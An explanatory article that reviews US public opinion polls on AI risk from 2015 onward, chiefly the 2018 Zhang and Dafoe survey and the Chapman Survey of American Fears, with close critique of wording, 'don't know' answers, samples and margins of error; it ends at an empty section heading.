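# American attitudes toward AI risk before ChatGPT: the Zhang and Dafoe survey and other baselines

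## How Americans were polled about AI before ChatGPT

Between 2015 and 2022, American universities, polling firms and think tanks surveyed the US public about whether they feared artificial intelligence (AI), expected harm from it or wanted it managed carefully. The best known survey is the one Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran in June 2018 for the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at the University of Oxford. Chapman University's recurring survey of American fears covers the same years, and Monmouth University and the Pew Research Center each asked questions that they later repeated. Most of the other polls were run only once.

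OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, and over the following year pollsters recorded a rise in American concern about AI. The size of that rise depends on what people thought beforehand, and evidence of those earlier views is patchy. Zhang (2021), in *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence*, observed that companies, think tanks and governments had done much of the early survey work, and that pollsters often asked about AI in general without saying where or how people would use it.

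### Baselines and same-wording comparisons

A baseline is a survey result from before ChatGPT's release that later results can be compared with. The comparison measures change only if both pollsters asked the same population the same question, with the same answer choices. Quinnipiac University (2026) did this when it asked adults in April 2025, and again in March 2026, how much they felt they knew about AI. The share answering "a great deal" or "a good amount" went from 47% to 45%. Because the question was the same, the difference must come from the people who answered it or from chance.

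More often, pollsters have asked similar questions that can't be compared directly, as in two surveys from the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Calice, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, found early in 2020 that 33% of adults thought AI would be mostly or very risky for "democratic society". A partly overlapping team, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, found in October 2025 that 49% thought it would be mostly or very risky for "society". Some of the 16-point difference is probably a real change in opinion, but nobody can say how much, because the researchers had also changed the question's wording, the panel company and the definition of AI that respondents read first. The new definition was longer and mentioned self-driving cars, military programs and machines replacing humans at many tasks.

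### Samples and survey modes

In a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from a list covering nearly the whole population, so each person's chance of selection is known. Northeastern University and Gallup used one for their autumn 2017 survey. Gallup drew households from the Postal Service's list of addresses, mailed each a questionnaire in English and Spanish, and selected the household member with the next birthday to respond. It sent reminder postcards, and 3,297 adults replied. Pollsters can also interview randomly recruited people online, as the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did with a standing panel.

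Most early AI polls relied on volunteers. For a matched opt-in panel, the pollster selects from people who have signed up to take surveys so that the group resembles the population. YouGov did this for the Wisconsin survey of 2020, matching 2,700 adults to the population on gender, age, race and education, and it used the same method for Zhang and Dafoe. Pollsters then usually weight the answers, counting some people as more than one and others as less. In a May 2018 poll by Brookings, a Washington think tank, people aged 18 to 24 made up 8.8% of respondents but 13.9% of adults who use the internet, so on age alone each young respondent had to count as about 1.6 people. Weighting corrects only for traits the pollster has measured. People who volunteer for online surveys may well be more at ease with computers than others of the same age and education, which could affect their answers about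 AI.

Survey mode, the way a pollster reaches respondents, can also shift results. People may answer a live telephone interviewer differently from an online form, which shows them every answer choice, including "don't know" if the pollster offers it. Brookings, which ran its own poll on the online service Google Surveys, cites a Pew assessment of the service that gives a rough idea of the size of the difference. Across 43 questions, Pew's telephone results and the Google results differed by a median of about three points. A three-point gap between an old telephone poll and a newer online one may therefore not reflect any change in opinion.

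### The margin of error for a difference

The margin of error is the range around a percentage that allows for chance in who ended up in the sample, by convention at 95% confidence. For a simple random sample and a result near 50%, the margin in percentage points is about 98 divided by the square root of the number of respondents. That gives 2.7 points for the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adults. Weighting makes a sample less precise, and pollsters express the loss as a "design effect". The margin is multiplied by the square root of the design effect, which was 1.68 for Annenberg, bringing its margin to roughly 3.5 points.

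When two surveys are independent of each other, the error in each adds to the uncertainty about the gap between them. If one has a margin of *a* points and the other a margin of *b*, then

margin of the difference = √(*a*² + *b*²)

Suppose one poll found that 40% of Americans were worried about AI, with a margin of error of 3 points, and a later poll found 46%, with a margin of 4. The difference is 6 points, and its margin is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points, so worry has probably risen by 1 to 11 points. If the second poll had found 44%, the 4-point difference would have been smaller than its margin, and the two polls could not have established any change.

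The margin of error covers only random sampling error. If the two Wisconsin surveys had been simple random samples, the margin on their difference would be under 3 points, so sampling error cannot account for a 16-point gap. The change in wording from "democratic society" to "society" might account for part of the gap, but the margin of error does not cover wording effects. For volunteer panels, even the basic margin rests on the assumption that the volunteers behave like a random sample after matching and weighting.

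### What the one-off polls found

The earliest wide-ranging poll came from Morning Consult, which surveyed 2,200 adults between 30 March and 1 April 2017. According to its *National Tracking Poll #170401* (2017), which gives registered voters' answers on other subjects, the firm interviewed people online and weighted the results by age, race, gender, education and region, with a margin of error of two points. Morning Consult's article on the AI questions, *What Americans Are Most Worried About When It Comes to Robots* (2017), reports that "just over half" of Americans supported continuing AI research, while 41% thought AI generally safe and 38% unsafe. GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI*, a chapter of the Zhang and Dafoe report, gives the exact figures on research as 51% for and 31% against.

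How many Americans considered themselves informed about AI depended on what the pollster asked about. *Poll Shows Strong Support for AI Regulation Though Respondents Admit Limited Knowledge* (Scherer, 2017), which reviewed the poll's 39 AI questions, reported that 21% of respondents had heard "nothing at all" about AI and another 27% "not much". In a separate Morning Consult poll for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, more than half chose one of those two answers about their knowledge of AI. Gallup reported that 55% of respondents to the autumn 2017 mail survey rated their understanding of what AI is as excellent or good. In Wisconsin's 2020 survey, fewer than 15% called themselves mostly or very informed about the science of AI, its applications, its effects or its regulation.

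In a Northeastern University and Gallup survey published in 2018, 76% of adults agreed that AI would fundamentally change how people work and live within the next ten years. Of that group, 77% expected the impact to be positive and 23% expected it to be negative. The 77% figure is often quoted as a sign of optimism, but GovAI mistakenly reports both percentages as shares of all Americans. As shares of all adults, about 59% expected a fundamental change for the better and about 17% expected one for the worse. It is unknown how the remaining quarter would have divided. The survey also found pessimism about jobs, with 73% of all adults expecting AI to eliminate more than it created.

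Brookings ran two polls in 2018 under Darrell West, its vice president of governance studies, both of adult internet users rather than all adults. The first surveyed 1,535 people on 9 to 11 May. When asked how worried they were about AI, 12% said they were very worried, 27% somewhat worried and 34% not very worried, while 27% did not know or gave no answer. The second surveyed 2,000 people on 19 to 21 August. Half could not say who should decide how AI systems are designed and deployed, while 19% chose the general public, 11% company leaders and 9% legislators.

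Opinion was still mixed in early 2020, when Calice and colleagues at Wisconsin ran their survey. They found that 53.3% supported research on AI, while 69.0% agreed that AI applications would have unintended consequences. In September 2021 Morning Consult surveyed 2,200 adults for the Stevens Institute of Technology, and 48% thought the positives of wider AI adoption outweighed the negatives (*A Perspective of Americans' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). After ChatGPT's release, the firm's *TechPulse 2023* (2023) described adults as "relatively unchanged" in their knowledge of AI.

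### How wording and answer choices moved the results

These polls overlap enough in subject to show how much the form of a question affects the answers. "Don't know" responses have the largest effect. On three subjects, Brookings recorded very high shares of people without an opinion, so its headline figures are low.

| Subject | Poll | Yes | Other answers | Unsure or no answer | Yes, among those with an opinion |
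|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will cost jobs on balance | Northeastern University and Gallup, 2017 | 73% | 27% | none shown | 73% |
| AI will reduce jobs | Brookings, May 2018 | 38% | 25% | 37% | 60% |
| Government should regulate AI | Morning Consult, 2017, from Scherer | 71% | 14% | 15% | 84% |
| Government should regulate AI | Brookings, May 2018 | 42% | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| AI is humanity's greatest existential threat | Morning Consult, 2017, from Scherer | 50% | 31% | 19% | 62% |
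| AI is a threat to human beings | Brookings, May 2018 | 32% | 24% | 44% | 57% |

In the raw figures, the share of respondents who believed AI threatens humanity fell by 18 points between the spring of 2017 and the spring of 2018. Excluding undecided respondents from both polls reduces the fall to 5 points, and the two questions were worded differently. The same adjustment shrinks the gap on jobs from 35 points to 13. The adjustment is crude because it assumes the undecided would have split like everyone else, but it suggests that much of the apparent disagreement among the polls comes from differences in how easily people could decline to answer.

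A neutral answer differs from "don't know" because it lets people who have thought about the matter say that they lean neither way. The Wisconsin researchers put one in the middle of a seven-point scale, and 29.7% chose it on the question about AI research. Support was 53.3%, close to Morning Consult's 51% three years earlier, but opposition was only 17%, compared with Morning Consult's 31%. A neutral answer may attract would-be supporters as well as would-be opponents, because when Zhang and Dafoe's survey offered both a neutral answer and "don't know", 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it, both below Morning Consult's figures. Pollsters have also worded the middle answer differently, and in 2015 Monmouth University let people say that AI would do "equal amounts of harm and good".

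The Northeastern and Gallup figure of 77% to 23% is odd because it leaves almost no one in the middle. The question as printed in the report includes "neither positive nor negative", but the table has only a "no impact" column, with fewer than half a percent in it. People in the same survey were willing to choose a middle answer on another question, where 28% said AI would have no impact on the gap between rich and poor. The mailed form probably gave respondents no real neutral choice on the question about work and life. If so, the 77% includes an unknown number of people with no strong view.

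Agree-or-disagree questions have a further problem, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, especially on a subject they have not considered before. Morning Consult used this form to ask whether AI was the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Half of respondents agreed, but only 38% in the same poll called AI unsafe, so at least 12% agreed with the statement without calling AI unsafe. Brookings avoided the problem by asking people to choose between "threat" and "no threat". The 2018 Oxford survey used the agree-or-disagree form to ask whether AI and robots require careful management.

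Small changes in what a question is about can affect results as much as the answer choices do. In the Wisconsin survey, the same people, answering on the same scale, gave 53.3% support to research on AI and 45.0% to its use. In the August Brookings poll, 30% thought AI technologies should be developed for warfare, but 45% did when the question added that adversaries were already developing them. Reported results can also depend on which answers are added together. In 2020, 33% of Americans thought AI was mostly or very risky for democratic society. Including those who answered "somewhat risky" raises the figure to 76%, which Calice and colleagues used in their summary.

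### The events of 2022 and 2023

Later comparisons turn on when each poll took place, relative to a few events:

- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- **14 March 2023:** OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model.
- **22 March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
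- **30 May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

A poll from the spring of 2023 may thus have been conducted after the letter but before the statement. This was true of *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023), for which Morning Consult interviewed 2,203 adults between 3 and 6 April. Its first AI question was how often people had used applications such as ChatGPT or Bard in the past month. The firm's 2017 poll had no equivalent question.

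## The Zhang and Dafoe survey of 2018

YouGov interviewed 2,387 American adults online between 6 and 14 June 2018 for Baobao Zhang, then a doctoral student at Yale, and Allan Dafoe, GovAI's director. It then selected 2,000 of them to match the population in the Census Bureau's 2016 American Community Survey by gender, age, race and education. The weights also accounted for region and 2016 presidential vote. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, funded the research. Zhang and Dafoe published the full results in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe 2020), a conference paper, covers the questions on governance and trust.

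Zhang and Dafoe pre-registered their analysis, meaning they filed a plan for it before they examined the data. In their conference paper, they claimed to have done this for "nearly all" of the analysis. Pre-registration stops researchers from trying many analyses and publishing only those with striking results. It does not protect against leading questions or unusual samples, which are greater dangers for a baseline.

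With 2,000 respondents, the margin of error is about 2.2 points before accounting for weighting. Many questions went to random subsets of 500 to 800 people, for whom it is closer to 4. The panel may also have been unusually technical. After weighting, 36% of respondents had taken a college computer science course, held a computing or engineering degree, or had programming experience. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A* does not list technical experience among the traits that YouGov weighted on. Support for developing AI was 58% in the experienced group and 31% among everyone else. If such people made up 25% of the population, overall support would be about 38% instead of the published 41%.

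### The careful-management question

The survey's most lopsided result came from a question borrowed from the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey. Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU but declining* reports that 91% of Europeans agreed in 2012 that robots require careful management, and 89% agreed in 2014. By March 2017 the statement also covered AI: "Robots and artificial intelligence are technologies that require careful management." Zhang and Dafoe kept the European answer choices but randomly assigned each respondent a version of the statement about AI, robots, or both.

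| Survey | Subject of the statement | Agree | Disagree | Don't know | Agree, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2018 | AI | 84% | 4% | 11% | 95% |
| US, 2018 | Robots | 82% | 8% | 10% | 92% |
| US, 2018 | AI and robots | 82% | 5% | 13% | 94% |
| US, 2018 | All three versions | 82% | 6% | 12% | 93% |
| EU, 2017 | Robots and AI | 88% | 7% | 5% | 93% |

The differences in answers to the three American versions were small enough to be due to chance, though with about 660 people answering each version, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of three or four points. Having found no clear difference, the researchers pooled the answers and compared the combined figure of 82% with Europe's 88%.

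"Don't know" answers account for all of that gap. Among people who gave an opinion, 93% agreed in both the United States and Europe. In the raw figures, the United States ranks above only Romania and Hungary among 29 countries, but without the "don't knows" it rises to about tenth from the bottom. Survey mode is a likely reason Americans chose "don't know" more often. The Europeans were interviewed face-to-face (Innovators Magazine, *Robots prove popular with Europeans*), while YouGov's respondents saw "don't know" on the screen.

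The 82% who agreed were probably endorsing care with new technology in general, not reacting to anything particular to AI. The same share agreed when the statement mentioned only robots. The statement names no regulator, rule or cost, so a person who wants companies to test their own products can agree with it, and so can a person who wants to ban the technology. Disagreeing meant rejecting careful management, which few people would do for any powerful machine. The agree-or-disagree format may also have raised the figure, since some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given.

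Agreement was much lower where the same survey did mention a downside. Among the 510 people who saw no extra arguments, 49% agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI even if this worsened an arms race with China. Just under 49% agreed that it should work hard to cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some American advantages. These statements concern a different subject and included a neutral response option, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to read the 82% as support for any actual policy.

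The result is also a poor baseline for measuring a later rise in concern, because agreement could rise by at most 18 points, and 12 of those would have to come from people who had no opinion in 2018. The share who "totally agree" was 52%, so it could rise more.

Europeans answered the same question again after ChatGPT. For the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), the polling company Verian interviewed 26,415 people in April and May 2024. Between 2017 and 2024, agreement fell four points to 84% and disagreement rose five points to 12%. The share who thought robots and AI were good for society also fell, from 68% to 63%. If the careful-management question measured worry, one would expect agreement to rise as enthusiasm fell. Differences between countries raise the same doubt. Danes were the most likely to call robots and AI good for society (84%), and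 94% of them wanted careful management.

The question is also vague enough for readers to add their own meaning. The European Commission's *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025), which announced the 2024 result, described the 84% as wanting careful management "to protect privacy and ensure transparency in the workplace". The question doesn't mention privacy, transparency or the workplace.

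No known American survey after 2018 repeats this question, or any of Zhang and Dafoe's other questions about AI, word for word, though one may exist in a little-noticed topline report. The only known comparison that uses the same wording before and after ChatGPT's release is European, and it shows a small fall.

### Support for AI and trust in those who would manage it

Americans were much less united on whether to develop AI at all, with 41% in support, 22% opposed, 28% neutral and 10% unsure. Each respondent had just read a definition of AI with five examples of its use, drawn at random from a list of 14. These examples may have raised support, since most of the 14 were plainly helpful, such as translating languages, blocking spam and diagnosing skin cancer, and none was military.

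The researchers then asked about high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. Support was 31% and opposition 27%, a lead of 4 points compared with 19 on the previous question. Answers to the two questions were fairly closely correlated (0.61). Women were less supportive than men, at 25% against 39%. Zhang and Dafoe pointed out that this fits poorly with the claim, sometimes made, that mainly men worry about advanced AI.

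Each respondent also judged five of 13 "governance challenges", rating how likely each was to affect large numbers of people within ten years and how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage it carefully. Respondents gave surveillance, fake and harmful online content, data privacy and cyber attacks the highest chances of doing so in the United States, averaging 66% to 69%. Importance ratings differed little across the 13 challenges, with averages from 2.47 to 2.62 on a scale from 0 to 3. They varied far more by age. About 85% of people over 73 called each challenge very important, compared with 40% of those under 38.

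The failure of critical AI systems received the lowest importance score, although respondents read that such failures might kill a tenth or more of all humans. Value alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values, scored higher, with physical harm to users as its example. The Zhang and Dafoe conference paper attributes the low score to people treating improbable events as less important. That is hard to reconcile with the 55% average chance that respondents gave to critical failures. Anyone who believed that figure should have ranked the issue first. More likely, people chose numbers near the middle of the probability scale without meaning much by them.

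Nearly everyone wanted AI to be carefully managed, but none of the 15 actors in the survey had the confidence of a majority. The researchers reported that 41% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in technology companies to manage AI in the public interest, the highest figure for any actor, and 26% had that much confidence in the federal government. (The topline percentages add up to 42% and 27%.) If "don't know" responses are excluded, the highest figure is still only about 48%.

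Trust in some groups to *develop* AI was a little higher, at 50% for university researchers and 49% for the US military. Facebook was at 19%. Its chief executive had testified to Congress about the Cambridge Analytica data scandal two months before the survey, but the company had also done badly in a pilot survey in July 2017, before the scandal became prominent.

People who trusted companies or governments more were no more likely to support developing AI, after the researchers controlled for demographic differences. In earlier research on genetically modified food and nanotechnology, by contrast, people who trusted the institutions involved were more accepting of the technology. The researchers had not pre-registered this part of the analysis, so the finding is best treated as a hypothesis for later studies to test.

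### AI among 15 global risks

At the start of the survey, before seeing any definition of AI, respondents considered five of 15 global risks adapted from a World Economic Forum list. A global risk meant an event that could cause significant harm to at least a tenth of the world's population. For each risk, respondents estimated the chance that it would happen within ten years and rated the damage from 0 (minimal) to 4 (catastrophic).

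| Risk | Average likelihood within ten years | Average impact (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | 69% | 2.87 |
| Cyber attacks | 68% | 2.85 |
| Failure to address climate change | 56% | 2.25 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 49% | 3.04 |
| Harmful consequences of synthetic biology | 45% | 2.33 |
| Harmful consequences of AI | 45% | 2.29 |

AI tied with synthetic biology for the lowest likelihood score, and only climate change scored lower for impact. GovAI mentions in a footnote that the 1,000 or so experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum also ranked "adverse consequences of technological advances", a category that included AI, as less likely and less damaging than other risks.

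Opinions about AI's potential impact varied widely, although the average rating was low. Of the 573 people who rated AI, 15% called the potential damage catastrophic, about the same share as for a global recession or a conflict between major countries. The average for AI was lower because 22% expected only minimal or minor damage, compared with 9% for a recession and 6% for a conflict.

When the researchers asked a random quarter of the sample which technologies use AI, 64% picked social robots and 56% picked driverless vehicles, but only 36% picked Google Search and 28% picked Netflix or Amazon recommendations. Many respondents may therefore have taken "harmful consequences of AI" to mean harm from robots.

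### High-level machine intelligence: harm and timing

Toward the end of the survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked respondents to suppose that high-level machine intelligence could be developed one day, and to say how it would affect humanity overall in the long run. More respondents expected harm (34%) than good (26%). Of all respondents, 22% chose "on balance bad", 12% chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction" and 5% chose "extremely good". A further 21% were neutral and 18% did not know.

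The 12% chose an answer that covers any extremely bad outcome, not just extinction. Only the bad end of the scale came with an example, which may have drawn some people toward that answer and put others off. The figure also doesn't measure worry, which was the subject of Monmouth University's question about AI as a threat to human existence.

The public ranked AI near the bottom of a list of risks, yet more people expected harm than good from advanced AI. These findings are in some tension, and Zhang and Dafoe offered two readings. The average American may not have regarded AI as a substantial global risk, or Americans may have had serious concerns about advanced AI in the long run but not expected the damage within ten years.

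Respondents expected high-level machine intelligence soon, which counts against the long-run reading. According to the report, the median respondent saw a 54% chance of it by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. The researchers suggested that the reading could still hold, because people might expect the machines within ten years and the harm some time after that, but the survey had no question that could test this.

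They also tried to combine the two results. Suppose that people believed global harm from AI could come only from high-level machine intelligence. Then

chance of harm = chance of the machines × chance of harm if the machines exist

and dividing 45% by 54% gives a conditional risk of about 83%, which the report puts at 80%. Taken literally, the average American would have thought that such machines, if built by 2028, would very probably bring a global disaster.

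This figure is unreliable because it is a ratio of two likelihood estimates, and Zhang and Dafoe warned against interpreting those literally. Added together, the average likelihoods of the 15 risks imply that about eight of them would strike within a decade, and the researchers thought that respondents might have been gravitating to the middle of the answer scale, a 40–60% chance. The assumption behind the calculation is also doubtful, because the same respondents thought it likely that AI would affect large numbers of people within ten years through surveillance and cyber attacks, neither of which requires machines that outperform humans at nearly everything.

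Even the 54% is less reliable than it looks. No answer choice stood for 54%; the nearest stood for 50% and 70%. Zhang and Dafoe routinely replaced each "don't know" with the average of the other answers, which was 54% on this question. About 13% of the sample answered "don't know", and the median falls among them. Without them, the median answer is "equally likely as unlikely", so the forecast is better described as uncertainty than as a prediction.

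The pessimism about outcomes is a more reliable finding than the forecast, and it is consistent with the range of opinion in the risk ranking. In both cases, roughly one in eight respondents chose the most extreme negative answer, while a larger group saw little to fear. The published tables don't show whether the same people gave these answers both times.

### The comparison with AI researchers

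The report compares the public's answers with those of AI researchers, whom Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2016. When forecasts were combined by the same method, the researchers gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061, and the American public gave the same chance by 2026.

Part of the 35-year difference may come from the definitions. Grace and colleagues asked about machines that were better than *all* humans at all tasks, which is a much higher standard than the median human. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this mattered much, because the public's forecasts in their 2017 pilot were similar under what they described as Grace's definition. But the pilot's wording, as they print it, concerned systems with the intelligence of "an average human being", so it doesn't show what the public would have said about the higher standard. The answers of respondents with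 computing or engineering degrees are better evidence. They saw the same definition as everyone else and gave a somewhat lower average chance for 2028 (48% against 55%), but their forecasts were still far more optimistic than the researchers'.

The two surveys asked about outcomes in different ways. The AI researchers spread probabilities over all the possible results, and on average they gave 27% to "extremely good" and 9% to "extremely bad". Members of the public had to choose a single result, so the 12% who chose "extremely bad" can't be compared with the researchers' 9% to show that the two groups were about equally afraid. A person who saw a 9% chance of catastrophe and a 60% chance of a good outcome would have chosen "good" in the American survey, and their answer would not have reflected the fear.

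### Jobs: a series that began in 1983

Zhang and Dafoe adapted one question from the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that asked Americans eight times between 1983 and 2003 whether "computers and factory automation will create more jobs than they will eliminate". They replaced "computers and factory automation" with "automation and AI". The old question had no time frame, so they also randomly assigned three-quarters of respondents a version with a time frame of 10, 20 or 50 years.

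The time frame made no detectable difference. With no time frame, 27% agreed that there would be more jobs and 49% disagreed, compared with 22% and 54% when the time frame was 50 years. The researchers found this puzzling, since automation should presumably reach more jobs over time. They suggested that people might expect a disruptive decade and then a recovery as institutions adapt.

Agreement was 12 points lower than in 2003, but disagreement had not grown. Instead, "don't know" answers had risen by 18 points. If the comparison uses the version of the question without a time frame, agreement among people with an opinion fell from about 41% to 35%, half the 12-point drop. The researchers gave three possible causes: the new wording, a real change of mind, and the switch from telephone interviews to an online form. Studies disagree on whether online surveys produce more "don't know" answers.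 The series therefore cannot show whether Americans had become more worried about automation in the 15 years before the survey.

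## The Chapman Survey of American Fears, 2015 to 2025

Chapman University in California has surveyed Americans about their fears almost every year since 2014. It repeats many of its questions, so its results can show changes over time that Zhang and Dafoe's single survey could not. In each wave since 2015, roughly 1,000 to 1,500 adults have said whether they are "not afraid", "slightly afraid", "afraid" or "very afraid" of dozens of things, from sharks to economic collapse. Chapman publishes the combined percentage who answer "afraid" or "very afraid".

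The published total counts only respondents who were afraid or very afraid. In 2025, that was 49.2% for AI replacing people in the workforce, but another 29.6% were slightly afraid, and only 21.2% were not afraid at all. Fearing something also differs from expecting it. In 2018, only 30.7% were afraid of computers replacing people in the workforce, according to Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears, 2018* (2018), although about half of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents that year expected no net gain in jobs from automation and AI.

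### Who answers the survey

The polling firm SSRS has conducted most of the recent waves. Its *American Fears Survey Methodology Report* (2019) covers the 2019 wave, and similar documents exist for 2022, 2024 and 2025. In its published results for 2015 and 2016, Chapman described its respondents as a random sample of adults but did not name the polling firm or the survey mode.

The SSRS waves are probability samples drawn from the firm's standing panel. In April 2022, SSRS invited 2,302 panelists and kept answers from 1,020, with a margin of error of 4.0 points (Rapoport and Kline 2022, *American Fears Survey Methodology Report*). In March and April 2025, it invited 1,999 and kept answers from 1,015, with a margin of error of 3.6 points (Rapoport, Kline and Enterline 2025, *Survey of American Fears Methods Report*). About half of those invited took part each time, but the response rate is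 2% when SSRS also counts everyone who declined to join the panel.

Everyone in those two waves answered online and in English. SSRS weighted the results to represent adults without internet access as well, but it had to infer their views from people who were online. That is a bigger assumption for questions about technology than for most others. It is less clear whether the 2024 wave was also conducted entirely online. Chapman University's *Chapman Survey of American Fears 2024 Key Findings* (2024) says households without internet could take part by phone, whereas SSRS's *Chapman University Unveils Annual Survey of American Fears* describes an online survey. SSRS is probably right, because in both 2022 and 2025 it excluded the panel members who answer by phone.

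### Fear of AI in 2015

Chapman asked about AI most fully in April 2015, when 1,541 adults rated 88 fears. Chapman University's *America's Top Fears 2015* (2015) gives four results about AI or robots:

| Fear | Afraid or very afraid |
|---|---|
| Robots replacing the workforce | 28.9% |
| Trusting AI to do work | 25.8% |
| Robots | 23.9% |
| Artificial intelligence | 22.2% |

AI tied with break-ins for 40th place. The top fear, government corruption, frightened 58.0% of respondents. Technology had the second-highest average score of the ten categories because of cyber-terrorism (44.8%), corporate tracking of personal data (44.6%) and government tracking (41.4%), not AI. Among the four results above, the one about losing jobs to robots was the highest. The sociologist Paul McClure, who also used Chapman's data, found that people who feared robots and AI tended to be more afraid of unemployment.

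Chapman University soon dropped its general questions about AI and robots. *America's Top Fears 2016* (2016) still mentions "artificial intelligence, robots, cyber-terrorism" in its description of the technology category, but neither AI nor robots is among the 79 fears it lists. Neither appears in the lists for 2018, 2019, 2020/21, 2022, 2024 or 2025. The 22.2% baseline therefore has no later figure to compare it with. Of its questions about AI and robots, Chapman has kept asking only the one about jobs.

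### The jobs question

Chapman has named three different technologies in this question:

| Wave | Technology replacing people in the workforce | Afraid or very afraid |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Robots | 28.9% |
| 2016 | Computers | 16.6% |
| 2017 | Computers | 25.3% |
| 2018 | Computers | 30.7% |
| 2019 | Computers | 36.8% |
| 2020/21 | Computers | 27.5% |
| 2022 | Computers | 27.6% |
| 2023 | Computers | 31.6% |
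| 2024 | AI | 46.8% |
| 2025 | AI | 49.2% |

The two largest changes between consecutive waves came when Chapman changed the technology named in the question. Fear fell by 12 points when "computers" replaced "robots", and rose by 15 when "AI" replaced "computers". The new wording may not explain all of the first change, because other technology fears also fell between 2015 and 2016, including fear of cyber-terrorism by 14 points and fear of corporate tracking by 16.

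The seven waves that asked about computers are better suited to same-wording comparisons, and they show that the result varied widely even before ChatGPT. Fear of computers taking jobs more than doubled between 2016 and 2019, then fell by almost half that increase by 2020/21. The 2023 figure was 15 points above the 2016 level but 5 points below the 2019 level, so the choice of baseline determines whether fear appears to have risen or fallen.

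### Comparing one fear with the rest of the list

Much of the early rise reflected a general increase in fear rather than anything specific to computers. Ed Day, a Chapman sociologist, later said that "Americans are more afraid of everything." Between 2016 and 2018, fear of polluted drinking water rose from 27.9% to 60.7%, and fear of air pollution from 20.7% to 55.1%. The tenth-ranked fear of 2016 stood at 35.5%, while all of the top ten in 2018 were above 50% (Sheth, 2019, *America's Top Fears 2019*).

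That was not quite true, because 14 of the 75 other fears on both the 2016 and 2018 lists declined, including fears of reptiles, needles and blood. The 75 fears still rose by an average of 8.4 points. Fear of computers replacing workers rose by 14.1 points, about 6 more than that average, but 17 other fears rose by more.

Sheth linked the growing fear for the environment to the election of Donald Trump. The election could plausibly explain more fear of pollution and climate change, but it less plausibly explains why fear of drunk drivers rose 15 points and fear of becoming seriously ill rose 24. Changes that large in two years may partly reflect a change in how the survey was carried out. Whatever the cause, comparing one fear with the others on the list removes the part of the change they share.

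Chapman University's *Chapman Survey of American Fears 2020/21 and 2022 Compared* (2022) shows that fear of computers taking jobs fell 9 points from 2019, to 27.5% in 2020/21, while other repeated fears fell by about 3 points on average. Before ChatGPT, this fear had therefore both risen and fallen by about 6 points more than the average fear, so a gap of that size after 2022 would not be unusual.

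Chapman changes its list from wave to wave, so a fear's rank can rise just because Chapman removed fears ranked above it. Comparing only repeated fears solves this problem, but the average still depends on which fears Chapman chose to keep. Pollution and natural disasters make up a large part of the list, and news about either can raise or lower several fears at once.

### The small rise of 2023

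Chapman University (2023) asked 1,014 adults about 97 fears in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. Fear of computers replacing people in the workforce rose from 27.6% to 31.6%. This was the largest rise among the fears repeated from an earlier survey, most of which fell. Fear of identity theft, for example, fell from 45.1% to 38.9%.

If weighting reduced the precision of the 2023 wave about as much as it had reduced that of the 2022 wave, the margin of error on the 4-point difference is about 5 points, so chance alone could have produced the rise. The rise deserves more weight because fear of computers taking jobs grew while most other fears declined. But one of the many repeated fears had to show the largest rise, and picking it out afterward makes it look more significant than it was. The result is weak evidence of a real increase, and it doesn't reflect anything that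 happened later in the year, including the rise in concern about AI that Pew recorded in the summer.

Two of the declines in 2023 were suspiciously large. Fear of unemployment fell by 19 points and fear of not being able to pay off college debt by 27. This is probably due to a change in how the percentages were calculated. People could answer "Doesn't apply to me" to these questions, and Chapman seems to have included those people in the total in some years but not in others.

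In the 2025 survey, 19.4% of all respondents were afraid of not being able to pay off college debt, but 55.1% had answered that the question did not apply to them. Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears 2025* (2025) leaves those people out and gives the figure as 43.1%. It does the same for unemployment, which raises the figure from 32.3% to 44.6%.

The 2022 questionnaire offered the same "Doesn't apply to me" answer. Chapman may have left people who chose it out of the 2022 percentages but included them in 2023. If they were as common in 2022 as in 2025, including them would have lowered the 2022 figure for unemployment from 43.9% to about 32%, and the figure for college debt from 43.0% to about 19%. The change in method would then explain about 12 points of the 19-point drop for unemployment and 24 points of the 27-point drop for college debt, leaving declines much closer to those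 of other fears.

The figures then jumped back up in 2025. Chapman University's *Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 10 (2024) and Wave 11 (2025)* (2025) lists a rise of 14.5 percentage points in fear of unemployment and 20.9 in fear of college debt. If all respondents are counted in both years, fear of unemployment rose by only 2 points and fear of college debt fell by 3.

The question about computers or AI taking jobs did not offer "Doesn't apply to me" in 2022 or 2025, so this problem should not have affected it. Most of the 2025 jump in fear of unemployment probably came from the calculation, but a reader could easily mistake it for evidence of economic anxiety about AI.

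### From "computers" to "AI" in 2024

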